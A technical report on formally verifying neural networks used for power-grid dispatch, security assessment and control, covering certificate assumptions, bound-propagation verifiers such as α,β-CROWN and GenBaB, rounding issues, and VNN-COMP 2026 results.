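# Formal verification of learned power-grid controllers and the validity of certificates when conditions change

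## Learned components in grid operation and what a certificate says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement in every case within a stated range. Engineers have long used it on computer chips, railway signalling and flight software. More recently, researchers have applied it to neural networks that choose how much each generator on a power grid produces, judge whether the grid could survive a fault, or keep adjusting voltage and frequency as conditions change. A successful proof is called a certificate. It covers one fixed neural network, combined with one fixed mathematical model of the grid, over one set of inputs. Real grids change from hour to hour as loads rise, lines trip and power plants shut down, so a certificate's usefulness depends on how closely its assumptions match the grid's conditions at the time.

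### The grid and its limits

Engineers model a grid as a set of buses joined by lines and transformers. A bus is a connection point, usually part of a substation. Generators feed power in at some buses, and loads draw it out. A single load may represent a whole town. The topology is the pattern of lines, transformers and generators in service at a given moment. Engineers usually express quantities in per unit (pu), meaning divided by a fixed base value. On a base of 100 megavolt-amperes, a load of 80 megawatts is 0.8 pu, and a 400-kilovolt bus at 392 kilovolts has a voltage of 0.98 pu.

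The voltage at each bus must stay near its nominal value, often within 5 or 10 per cent. Each line can carry only so much power before it overheats, and each generator has a minimum and a maximum output. The whole connected system shares a single frequency, which is 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. Steiner explains in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, writing about the Swiss operator Swissgrid, that frequency holds steady only while generation matches consumption. When consumption exceeds generation, the spinning generators slow down and frequency falls. It falls faster in a system with low inertia, which has little heavy rotating machinery to release stored energy.

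Operators also plan for failures under the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any one element. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of learned dispatch methods, includes a standard test grid with 118 buses, 186 lines and 54 generators. Counting the loss of each line and each generator, this grid has 240 single outages to check for every operating point.

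### AC power flow and its linear approximation

Power in an alternating-current grid has an active part $P$, which does useful work, and a reactive part $Q$, which surges back and forth between sources and loads and strongly affects voltage. At every bus $i$, generation minus demand must equal what flows away through the lines:

$$P_{g,i}-P_{d,i}=V_i\sum_j V_j\,(G_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij}+B_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij})$$

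$$Q_{g,i}-Q_{d,i}=V_i\sum_j V_j\,(G_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij}-B_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij})$$

The subscripts $g$ and $d$ mark generation and demand, $V_i$ is the voltage magnitude, and $\theta_{ij}=\theta_i-\theta_j$ is the difference in phase angle between two buses. $G_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ are constants that follow from the topology and the electrical properties of the lines. AC optimal power flow (AC-OPF) is the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that satisfy these equations and the grid's limits:

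$$\min_{P_g,\,Q_g,\,V,\,\theta}\ \sum_i c_i(P_{g,i})\quad\text{subject to the two balance equations and}$$

$$P_g^{\min}\le P_g\le P_g^{\max},\quad Q_g^{\min}\le Q_g\le Q_g^{\max},\quad V^{\min}\le V\le V^{\max},$$

$$|\theta_{ij}|\le\theta_{ij}^{\max},\quad P_{ij}^2+Q_{ij}^2\le (S_{ij}^{\max})^2 .$$

The flows $P_{ij}$ and $Q_{ij}$ on the line between buses $i$ and $j$ also depend on the voltages and angles. The products of voltages and the sines and cosines make the problem non-convex, so a solver that only moves downhill may not reach the best answer.

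The DC approximation, which despite its name involves no direct current, removes these nonlinearities. It fixes every voltage at 1.0 pu, neglects line resistance (so $G_{ij}=0$), and replaces $\sin\theta_{ij}$ by $\theta_{ij}$, which is accurate for small angles. Reactive power drops out and what remains is linear:

$$P_{g,i}-P_{d,i}=\sum_j B_{ij}(\theta_i-\theta_j),\qquad |B_{ij}(\theta_i-\theta_j)|\le P_{ij}^{\max}.$$

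DC-OPF minimises the same cost under these constraints. Microsoft Research's *GridSFM* (2026), which announces a neural network for AC-OPF, reports that DC-OPF takes seconds while the full AC problem takes minutes to hours, and that most outage screening and planning studies therefore use the DC version. However, DC-OPF cannot check voltages, and on stressed cases its dispatch cost can differ from the AC optimum by more than 10%.

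### Dispatch networks, security classifiers and feedback controllers

Most of the AI that utilities use today does none of this. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, lists maintenance scheduling and demand forecasting as typical applications, and reports that outputs nobody can audit hold back wider use. Verification research addresses components that work closer to the physical grid, and some of these are nearer to deployment than others.

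A dispatch network predicts the solution of AC-OPF or DC-OPF from the loads in one pass, replacing the optimization solver. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) compares two common designs. One outputs the generators' active power and voltage settings, and a conventional power-flow solver then computes the rest of the grid state. The other outputs the voltage at every bus, from which line flows and generation follow by algebra. The choice affects verification because a verifier can trace bounds through algebra but not through an iterative solver.

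Dispatch networks remain research tools. Microsoft's *Grid Small Foundation Model (GridSFM)* (2026), the model card for the open version of the network just mentioned, reports a median cost gap of 2.4% against the AC solver on 540 test scenarios from 54 grids. The mean gap was 3.9%, worse than the 2.8% of plain DC-OPF, though DC-OPF yields no voltages. Microsoft restricts the model to research and rules out real-time operational decisions. That caution looks justified for the whole field. When Liu and colleagues moved their best-ranked AC method, an ordinary feedforward network, from normal to heavily loaded and congested conditions on the 118-bus grid, its prediction error rose from 0.306% to 87.063%. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* describes federally backed US grid models whose developers are aiming first at planning, such as the studies done before a new data centre is connected.

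Networks small enough to verify easily may not be expressive enough for real grid data. *Rethinking Neural Width for Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow Proxies* (2026) reports cost gaps as low as 0.03% from deliberately small networks, and presents their small size as an aid to formal verification. But *Learning to Optimally Dispatch Power* (2025), which tested learned reactive-power dispatch on nationwide measured data, found that those data were more complex than synthetic data and needed more expressive models.

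A security classifier takes the state of the grid and predicts whether it would ride through a given disturbance. The conventional method, simulating the seconds after each fault, is slow. *Practical implementation and Operational Experience of Machine Learning Surrogate Model* (Giannuzzi, 2026) describes a classifier at Terna, the Italian transmission operator, that combines boosted decision trees with a deep neural network to classify the grid state in real time. It also describes three applications for the national control room. A certificate for the neural network alone would not cover such an ensemble. Some tools predict a number instead of a class. The models in *Explainable machine learning for real time frequency stability assessment* (Papadopoulos, Kilembe and colleagues, 2026) predict the lowest frequency anywhere on the system after a specified disturbance, and applying a threshold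 to that number gives a classifier. Georgia Tech (2026) reports a research design in which the classifier screens control commands. A protocol intercepts any command that the network flags as harmful and routes it to a human operator or a second automated system.

These classifiers are closer than dispatch networks to being used in an advisory role. Practitioners are still working out how to trust them. In *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control*, prepared for the Paris session of the international engineering association CIGRE, Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) ask how machine learning can support real-time security assessment while preserving traceability, validation and operator trust.

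A feedback controller measures the system, acts, and measures again. Each action changes the state that the controller measures next, so the whole trajectory has to stay safe and, usually, settle. Keeping every single output within a limit does not guarantee this. Among learned components, feedback controllers have the strongest evidence of real use, at least for slower, supervisory decisions. *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence for Voltage and Reactive Power Control* (Fukuzawa, Asami and Osaki, 2026) describes a system that has assisted operators in the Nagano region of Japan since 16 May 2023. It uses neural networks and random forests to recommend voltage settings. Oliveira and colleagues report that it has cut the number of switching operations while keeping voltages in their target ranges.

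Two systems from 2025 and 2026 act without waiting for approval. Between January and May 2025, Swissgrid put into operation a tool that activates balancing energy automatically while operators keep an overview. Steiner calls it AI without naming the type of model, so it may contain no neural network. Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026, as solar output surged in one Chinese county, an agent built with reinforcement learning ordered hydropower units to stop and changed the operating mode of five lines. The agent was controlling real equipment, though in a pilot on a distribution grid.

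### What a certificate consists of

Every certificate for these components has the same logical form:

$$h(x)>0\quad\text{for all }x\in C .$$

The input $x$ may be a vector of loads, measurements or system states, and $C$ is the operating set, the inputs over which the claim holds. The function $h$ is a safety margin. To compute it, one runs $x$ through the network, puts the output into the grid equations, and subtracts the resulting quantity from its limit. For line overload, $h(x)=S^{\max}-|S(x)|$. Giraud and colleagues state the same requirement differently: the network's output must lie in the feasible set for every input in the domain. Defining one margin for each limit converts their version into this one. If the smallest margin over $C$ is negative, its absolute value is the worst-case violation, the largest amount by which a limit is broken anywhere in the set.

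A grid with two buses is enough for an example. A cheap generator at bus 1 supplies a load $d$ at bus 2 over a line with a limit of 0.8 pu, and an expensive generator at bus 2 covers whatever the line does not bring. A small network sets the cheap generator to

$$p(d)=d-\max(0,\,d-0.75).$$

In the DC model, the flow on the line equals $p(d)$, so the margin is $h(d)=0.8-p(d)$. The operating set is all loads from 0.5 to 1.2 pu. Over this set, the network never sets $p(d)$ above 0.75 pu, so the margin never falls below 0.05 pu and the certificate holds.

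It rests on five things, and a change in any one of them calls for a new argument:

- The fixed weights. Retraining the network, or storing its weights at lower precision, produces a different function.
- The grid model, meaning the topology, the line constants and the choice of equations. A proof on the DC equations bounds DC flows, which are not the flows that heat the actual line.
- The operating set, in practice often a box that allows each load to vary between a lower and an upper value.
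- The property, which is the inequality itself. A proof that generators stay within their limits establishes nothing about voltages.
- The arithmetic. The theorem usually concerns real numbers, whereas computers round after almost every operation, both when the verifier runs and when the network does. A margin of 0.05 pu will survive ordinary rounding. A margin of a billionth may not, unless the verifier accounts for it.

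The N-1 rule also fits this form. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) poses the line-flow limits of N-1 DC-OPF as a minimisation over a set of loads, with outages included in the property. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to general nonlinear computations. Its applications include AC-OPF, which uses the full AC equations.

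### Soundness, completeness and testing

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property. The two-bus network shows how a verifier can be sound without being complete. A crude method bounds each part of $p(d)$ separately. Since $d$ is at most 1.2 and the subtracted term is at least 0, $p(d)$ is at most 1.2 and the margin is at least −0.4 pu. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property, so the method returns "unknown". A complete method splits the problem at $d=0.75$. Below that point the subtracted term is zero and $p(d)=d\le 0.75$; above it, $p(d)$ is exactly 0.75. The property holds in both cases, so it is proved. This is a simple example of branch and bound. For neural networks built from such piecewise-linear functions, the number of cases is finite, though it can double with every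 unit. Sines and products can't be split into a finite number of linear cases, which makes completeness harder to achieve for AC problems.

If a sound verifier returns "unknown", the network may still be safe, and users who need a definite answer can use more computation or retrain the network. An unsound verifier is worse than none because it can certify an unsafe network as safe.

Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022) point out in *Closing the Loop* that testing a network on a large number of cases gives a purely statistical assessment, with no indication of how the network behaves at unseen points. More testing does not solve this, because there are too many combinations of inputs to try. By their count, ten inputs with ten values each already make ten billion combinations. The 118-bus grid has 99 loads, and trying every combination of a high and a low value for each would take about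 $6\times10^{29}$ runs and still leave the values in between untested.

Test sets can also leave out the hard cases. Liu and colleagues kept only load patterns for which the reference solver found a feasible solution, and computed their AC scores only where the power flow converged. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but the scores don't measure performance on the excluded cases. Testing can still support a weaker claim than proof. After 10,000 independent samples without a violation, one can say with 95% confidence that violations occur in fewer than about 0.03% of cases, as long as future cases come from the same distribution. Tests can also use measured data and detailed simulators that are too complicated for a verifier.

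### Three kinds of change

In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Dalrymple (2025) argues for mathematical guarantees because tests reach only a tiny fraction of possible scenarios, but adds that a guarantee holds only while the deployment matches the mathematical model. Dalrymple, who directs a British government research programme on such guarantees, proposes that operators monitor that match continuously. This report uses the two-bus grid to distinguish the ways a mismatch can arise.

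An input shift inside the set is a change in how often different inputs occur, with all of them still in $C$. If a new factory makes once-rare loads near 1.2 pu common, the certificate remains valid because it doesn't depend on how often each input occurs. The 95% confidence statement from the test does depend on this, so it may no longer hold.

If the load reaches 1.4 pu, for example, the input is outside the set and the certificate gives no information about what the network will do. The network in the example would still stay within the line limit, but showing this takes a new proof, and a larger network might exceed the limit.

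A grid-model shift is a change in the physical system, such as a line outage or a loss of inertia, after which the equations in the proof no longer describe that system. Suppose the line consists of two identical circuits and one trips. The remaining circuit can carry 0.4 pu, but the neural network, whose only input is the load, still sends up to 0.75 pu. The line can therefore overload even though every input lies inside the operating set and the proof contains no error.

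## How bound propagation handles general nonlinear functions

The crude method failed on the two-bus network because it bounded the load $d$ and the correction $\max(0,\,d-0.75)$ separately, although the correction depends on the load. Linear bound propagation keeps track of that dependence. It encloses each nonlinear step between two straight lines, or two planes if the step has two inputs, and then combines these into a linear function of the input that lies below the safety margin everywhere in the operating set. The verifier α,β-CROWN extends CROWN, a linear bound propagation method from 2018.

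### Backward substitution

A verifier first writes the margin $h(x)$ as a computation graph of elementary operations such as additions, products, sines and activation functions. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that the graph can contain both a neural network and the physical equations that act on its output. The verifier treats the whole graph as one function. It can handle any operation with known valid linear bounds. These operations currently include division, square roots, exponentials and the trigonometric functions.

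Take a simple chain of operations, with $y_0=x$ as the input and $y_i$ as the vector of values after step $i$. Suppose that each step has linear bounds in terms of the step before:

$$\underline a_i\,y_{i-1}+\underline b_i\ \le\ y_i\ \le\ \overline a_i\,y_{i-1}+\overline b_i .$$

If the verifier has already shown that $h(x)\ge A_i y_i+c_i$, it can replace $y_i$ by its bounds and move one step closer to the input:

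$$h(x)\ \ge\ \underbrace{(A_i^+\underline a_i+A_i^-\overline a_i)}_{A_{i-1}}\,y_{i-1}+\underbrace{A_i^+\underline b_i+A_i^-\overline b_i+c_i}_{c_{i-1}} .$$

Here $A_i^+$ keeps the positive entries of $A_i$ and $A_i^-$ keeps the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The split is necessary because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. For example, a lower bound on $-3y$ requires an upper bound on $y$.

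The process starts at the output with the trivial statement $h\ge 1\cdot h+0$ and ends with $h(x)\ge A_0x+c_0$. Over a box $\ell\le x\le u$, a linear function takes its minimum at a corner, which the verifier finds one coordinate at a time:

$$\min_{\ell\le x\le u}(A_0x+c_0)=A_0^+\ell+A_0^-u+c_0 .$$

If this minimum is positive, the property holds throughout the box. For a box centred on $x_0$ that extends $\epsilon$ either way along each coordinate, the minimum is $A_0x_0-\epsilon\lVert A_0\rVert_1+c_0$, where $\lVert A_0\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

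The lines that enclose a nonlinear step depend on the range of its input, and a narrower range allows tighter lines. To bound this range, the verifier treats the step's input as if it were the output and runs the same procedure on the part of the graph before it. When a value feeds several later operations, the verifier adds up the coefficients from all of them before moving further back. Li and colleagues estimate that one backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, so graphics processors can run thousands of passes in parallel.

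### Optimised slopes and split constraints

ReLU, the function $\max(0,z)$, is the most common activation function in the networks that verifiers handle. If the range of $z$ lies entirely on one side of zero, the function is linear there and needs no relaxation. If $\ell<0<u$, valid bounds are

$$\alpha z\ \le\ \max(0,z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-\ell)}{u-\ell},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1 .$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line is valid for every slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. CROWN fixes this slope in advance, whereas α-CROWN adjusts all the slopes in the network by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. Every choice of slopes in this range gives a correct bound, so the verifier can stop the optimisation at any time.

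On the two-bus network the margin is $h(d)=0.8-d+\max(0,\,d-0.75)$ and $d$ runs from 0.5 to 1.2 pu. The ReLU term has a positive coefficient, so its lower line applies:

$$h(d)\ \ge\ 0.8-d+\alpha\,(d-0.75).$$

The minimum over the box is $-0.4+0.45\alpha$. With $\alpha=0$ this is $-0.4$, the same useless bound the crude method gave. With $\alpha=1$ the load cancels and the bound is 0.05 pu for every $d$, which is the exact worst case. A single pass with the right slope therefore proves the property without any splitting.

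Larger networks usually need splitting. A verifier splits a ReLU at zero into one case with $z\ge0$ and another with $z\le0$. The ReLU is linear in each case, but the input box stays the same, so the bound may still cover inputs outside the case. In the two-bus example, the case $z\le0$ gives $h(d)=0.8-d$. This case contains only loads up to 0.75 pu, but minimising over the whole box gives $-0.4$ again, at a load of 1.2 pu.

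β-CROWN corrects this with Lagrange multipliers, which are adjustable weights on the constraints that the splits introduce. Since $z\le0$ in this case, adding $\beta z$ with $\beta\ge0$ can only lower the expression:

$$h(d)\ \ge\ 0.8-d+\beta\,(d-0.75).$$

With $\beta=1$, the minimum over the full box rises to 0.05 pu. As with $\alpha$, every permitted value of $\beta$ gives a valid bound, and the verifier searches for the best one. α,β-CROWN is named after these two sets of parameters.

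### Sines, squares and products

Splitting a ReLU at zero removes its relaxation error because each half is a straight line. Sine, sigmoid (an S-shaped activation function) and the square function stay curved however finely they are divided, so each split reduces the error but never eliminates it. Zero is also no longer the obvious place to split.

The bounding lines for a sine, for example, depend on the interval. Between 0 and $\pi$ the curve bends downwards, so the chord between the end points lies below it and any tangent lies above. Between $-\pi$ and 0 the reverse is true. If the curve bends both ways within an interval, the verifier uses tangents for both the upper and lower bounds, unless the chord is a valid bound. Shi and colleagues made the points of tangency adjustable, so the optimiser can tune them as it does the slope $\alpha$.

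A product of two variables needs planes instead of lines. For $x$ in $[\ell_x,u_x]$ and $y$ in $[\ell_y,u_y]$, the tightest ones come from four inequalities that bear the name of the mathematician McCormick:

$$(x-\ell_x)(y-\ell_y)\ge0,\qquad (u_x-x)(u_y-y)\ge0,$$

$$(u_x-x)(y-\ell_y)\ge0,\qquad (x-\ell_x)(u_y-y)\ge0 .$$

Each inequality holds because the product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. Multiplying out the first line gives two planes that lie below $xy$, and the second line gives two that lie above it. The first inequality, for example, becomes $xy\ge\ell_x y+\ell_y x-\ell_x\ell_y$. Any weighted average of the two lower planes is also a valid lower bound, and the same holds for the upper planes. The verifier can optimise these weights, which add two parameters per product.

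Products of bus voltages appear throughout the AC power-flow equations. Suppose that $V_1$ and $V_2$ both lie between 0.94 and 1.06 pu. At the centre, where both equal 1, the first lower plane gives

$$0.94+0.94-0.94^2=0.9964,$$

and the first upper plane gives $0.94+1.06-1.06\times0.94=1.0036$. The true product is 1, and the gap between the bounds is 0.0072. In general the gap at the centre is half the product of the two interval widths, here $0.12\times0.12/2$.

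Splitting $V_1$ at 1.00 and keeping the lower half, from 0.94 to 1.00, moves the centre to $V_1=0.97$ and $V_2=1$. The bounds there are 0.9682 and 0.9718, so the gap has halved to 0.0036. Getting it below 0.0001 takes seven halvings in total, or 128 cases if the verifier splits the whole box evenly. The 118-bus grid has 186 lines, each with its own voltage product, and splitting every product just once would create about $10^{56}$ combinations, so a verifier has to choose its splits carefully.

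### GenBaB: choosing what to split and where

Shi and colleagues designed GenBaB to make these choices for any nonlinear function. It keeps a pool of unsolved cases, each with its own intermediate bounds. In each round, it takes a batch of cases from the pool, picks one intermediate value in each, and splits that value's range $[\ell,u]$ at a point $p$. It then computes a new bound on the margin for each half. If the bound is positive, that half is proved. Otherwise, it goes back into the pool to be split further. The rounds continue until the pool is empty or time runs out.

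GenBaB splits the ranges of values rather than individual operations, because one value may feed several nonlinear operations. For example, a bus voltage appears in a product for every line connected to that bus, so narrowing the voltage's range tightens the relaxations of all those products at once.

To choose $p$, GenBaB measures the area between the upper and lower lines on both sides of the split:

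$$T(p)=\int_\ell^p\big[(\overline a_1x+\overline b_1)-(\underline a_1x+\underline b_1)\big]dx+\int_p^u\big[(\overline a_2x+\overline b_2)-(\underline a_2x+\underline b_2)\big]dx .$$

The lines with subscript 1 enclose the function on $[\ell,p]$ and those with subscript 2 on $[p,u]$. A smaller area means tighter relaxations. The best point for a square is the middle of the interval, but for a sine it often is not. For a sine on the interval from −0.5 to 1.5, the tightest pair of lines leaves an area of about 0.44. Splitting at the midpoint, 0.5, reduces the total to 0.113, but splitting near 0.76 reduces it to about 0.08. GenBaB uses a multiple integral for functions of several variables, and if a value feeds several operations, it adds up their areas.

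Solving this small optimisation problem at every split would be slow, so GenBaB solves it in advance. It takes pairs of end points between −5 and 5, in steps of 0.01 for functions of one variable and 0.1 for functions of two, and stores the best splitting point for each pair in a lookup table. During verification it looks up the nearest stored pair, and if that gives no valid point it splits in the middle. Building the table took 112 seconds for a sine network and about 12 to 13 minutes for networks with products, and the table can be reused for all later proofs about that model. An imprecise entry can slow verification but cannot make a proof wrong, because the two parts cover the original range wherever the split falls.

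Choosing which value to split is harder. Computing the exact improvement for every candidate would take a full backward pass for each. GenBaB estimates it with a shortcut. During the initial verification it stores, for every candidate value $v$, linear bounds directly in terms of the input:

$$\underline s\,x+\underline t\ \le\ v\ \le\ \overline s\,x+\overline t .$$

Splitting $v$ changes only the relaxations of the operations that $v$ feeds, because GenBaB leaves all other intermediate bounds as they were. It recomputes the bound from those operations back to $v$, which gives an expression $A^{(k)}v+c^{(k)}$ for each half $k$. It then inserts the stored bounds and jumps straight to the input:

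$$\big(A^{(k)+}\underline s+A^{(k)-}\overline s\big)x+A^{(k)+}\underline t+A^{(k)-}\overline t+c^{(k)} .$$

The method ranks the candidates by the minimum over the box. BaBSR, an older heuristic for ReLU networks, stops before reaching the input and discards the linear term, which makes it less accurate for curved functions.

Shi and colleagues tested the method mainly on image classifiers. The verifier had to prove that no change of up to 1/255 in any pixel value would alter the predicted class. The researchers removed images that plain CROWN could verify and images for which an attack had found a counterexample, kept at most 100 of the rest, and gave the verifier 300 seconds for each. On a sine network with four layers of 100 neurons (4×100), α,β-CROWN without splitting proved 4 of the 100 cases and GenBaB proved 60. The table includes ablation tests, which add the method's parts one at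 a time. GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU.

| Network | No splitting | Basic splitting | With shortcut heuristic | With optimised points too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, 4×100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| Sine, 4×500 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| Sigmoid, 4×100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| GeLU, 4×100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GeLU, 4×500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

Basic splitting uses a generalised form of BaBSR and always divides ranges in the middle. For sine and sigmoid, nearly all the improvement comes from choosing which value to split. Optimised split points matter more for the small GeLU network, and on the large one the shortcut heuristic alone did slightly worse than the basic method. These success rates cover only hard cases, so the verifier would succeed more often on ordinary images. The 40 sine cases without a proof remain open, since the attack found no counterexample either.

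The sine results come from image classifiers, but they are relevant to power grids because AC power flow also contains the sine function. Splitting also increased the number of proofs in the AC-OPF application.

### What limits scale

Computing exact bounds for a neural network is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential work in the worst case. In practice, much of the difficulty comes from loose intermediate bounds. Each layer's relaxation depends on the ranges from earlier layers, and these ranges grow wider with depth. GenBaB saves time by not recomputing them after a split, but as a result, a split in an early layer does not tighten the relaxations in most later ones. On a nine-layer sigmoid network for handwritten digits, the verifier proved 62 of 100 cases both with and without splitting. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds were too loose for splitting to help,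 possibly because the network had not been trained for robustness. GenBaB also proved fewer cases on wider networks. Its 60 proofs on the sine network fell to 35 with 200 neurons per layer and to 22 with 500.

A verifier can also split the input box. Li and colleagues describe two rules for choosing which side to cut. The simple rule cuts the longest side. The other cuts the side whose input contributes most to the variation of the linear bound, as measured by $|A_{0,k}|(u_k-\ell_k)$. Input splitting tightens every relaxation in the graph because all the intermediate ranges shrink with the box. Repeated splitting will eventually prove that the true worst-case margin is positive if it is clearly above zero, but might continue forever if the margin is exactly zero.

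Splitting input ranges works well for controllers with a few state variables. Dispatch networks, however, have one or two inputs per load, and halving the range of each of 22 inputs once gives more than four million boxes. For such networks, verifiers depend more on splitting the ranges of intermediate values.

α,β-CROWN tries cheaper steps before it splits at all. It first searches for a counterexample by projected gradient descent, which moves an input step by step towards a lower margin and pulls it back whenever it leaves the operating set. If the search fails, the verifier runs one round of bound propagation, and only then starts branch and bound. Newer techniques reduce the work further. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, include a description of Clip-and-Verify, an addition to α,β-CROWN that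 removes parts of a case in which no counterexample can exist. Its developers report that it cut problem size and running time by more than half on proofs of controller stability.

Many problems still end in a timeout. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to certify. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties and left 2,994 unresolved, which alone took more than 800 hours of computing time. The share left unresolved varied from 1.3% to 14.3% between networks, so a time limit that suits one network may be far too short for another.

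### Rounding and the validity of counterexamples

The derivation above assumes exact arithmetic, but verifiers use floating-point numbers. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 1 are about $10^{-7}$ apart, and rounding errors can accumulate over millions of operations.

A verifier can account for rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT, which took third place in the 2026 competition, offers floating-point soundness, but only when it runs on a CPU, according to its developers' 2026 description. α,β-CROWN runs in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, and its entry in the competition report includes no similar guarantee. As a safeguard, users can repeat the computation in 64-bit arithmetic or accept a proof only if the bound exceeds an estimate of the accumulated error.

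Floating-point addition can give slightly different totals when the order of the terms changes, so two computers running the same deployed network may produce different outputs for the same input. A counterexample that barely breaks a limit may therefore violate the property on one machine and satisfy it on another.

Earlier competitions dealt with this by accepting counterexamples that met the stated conditions within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this relaxes the property, so one tool could correctly prove the original while another produced an accepted counterexample to the relaxed version. In 2026 the organisers required the input to lie exactly within the operating set. They then ran the network in a fixed software environment and checked its output. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample counted as correct and could overturn another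 tool's proof. If it did so only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool still received full points, but the counterexample could not be used against other tools.

For an output in per unit on a base of 100 megavolt-amperes, $10^{-4}$ is 10 kilovolt-amperes, which is negligible on a transmission line. The rule makes competition results reproducible, but the reference computation also rounds, so the most borderline cases remain unresolved.

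### Wrong answers in VNN-COMP 2026

The competition provides direct but incomplete evidence of how often verifiers make mistakes. Its organisers ran 13 tools on hardware of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and an incorrect answer lost 150. The best tool on each benchmark scored 100 and the others were scaled in proportion, so the maximum over the main track's 24 benchmarks was 2,400.

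| Tool | Score | Problems solved (of 3,373) | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
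| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, combines bound propagation with several other methods and received no penalties. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

The last column counts both false proofs, which are dangerous, and missing or invalid counterexamples, which are mostly a nuisance. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples it reported, so most of its 955 errors may be invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on a single benchmark of text classifiers. α,β-CROWN made its one error on SoundnessBench, a set of problems whose designers hid counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. The published count does not show which kind of error it was.

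A low number of penalties is weak evidence that a tool is sound. When tools disagree, the organisers require the one reporting a violation to prove it, so a false proof usually draws no penalty unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples the network's outputs and searches for extremes, and its developer calls its positive answers unsound. It declared 204 properties proved and received only two penalties in the whole competition.

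The benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, is another example. Its designers removed most cases with known counterexamples and warn that it may not expose unsound tools. ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties and took first place, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The other 77 proofs may be valid, but no other result in the competition confirms them.

Problems with known answers provide a better test. Besides SoundnessBench, the competition included 100 networks that encode logic puzzles, half of them solvable and half not. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck answered all 100 correctly. Comparing published results can also reveal errors. Shi and colleagues noticed that an earlier paper on the verifier Marabou reported proofs for 96 of 100 cases on a sigmoid network. An attack found counterexamples for eight of the 100, so at least four of the proofs must have been false.

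Errors can also arise when a tool reads the specification. Until 2026, the competition's specification language, VNN-LIB, had no precise grammar, and each team wrote its own program to read it. Small differences in interpretation could lead two tools to prove different statements. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and shared software for reading specifications.

### Proofs that others can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on the input and looking at the output. When a verifier reports that a property is proved, however, readers have to trust the result unless the verifier also supplies its reasoning. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term requirement for the competition, but they are not yet mandatory.

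Bound propagation is well suited to producing proofs that a separate program can check. A proof could list the final cases and the slopes and multipliers that the verifier used in each. The checker would confirm that the cases cover the operating set, repeat the substitutions in exact or safely rounded arithmetic, and check that every bound is positive. It would not have to repeat the search or rely on the verifier's heuristics, since any slope between 0 and 1 and any non-negative multiplier gives a valid bound. The checker could be far smaller than the verifier, and so easier to inspect. However, the proof file might be very large, because a hard proof can involve tens of thousands of cases or more.

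Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, which check mathematical arguments down to their basic logical steps, would offer even stronger assurance. Daggitt (2026), a co-author of the new version of VNN-LIB, describes the obvious approach of defining the network inside the proof assistant and calling an external verifier from there. This fails in practice because writing down a network with tens of millions of parameters can crash the proof assistant. Networks for power grids may be easier to handle, since those in the competition's power-flow benchmark have between 4,000 and 680,000 parameters.

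## Writing the grid's equations as a verification problem

Each network in the competition's power-flow benchmark, ml4acopf, has two parts. The first is an ordinary ReLU network that predicts an AC-OPF solution from the active and reactive loads. The second, which has no trained weights, applies the power-flow equations to the predicted solution and outputs how much that solution violates each constraint. The property to verify is an upper bound on these violations.

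Ladner and colleagues list four types of constraint in the benchmark: power balance at each bus, flow limits on lines, output limits on generators, and voltage limits. The designers put the equations inside the neural network because the first version of VNN-LIB could not express sines and cosines. Version 2.0 supports nonlinear operations, so future benchmarks could state the equations in the specification, where they are easier to inspect. Someone has to inspect them in either case, because if a line constant is wrong, the verifier's proof will be correct for a grid with that constant but may not hold for the real one.

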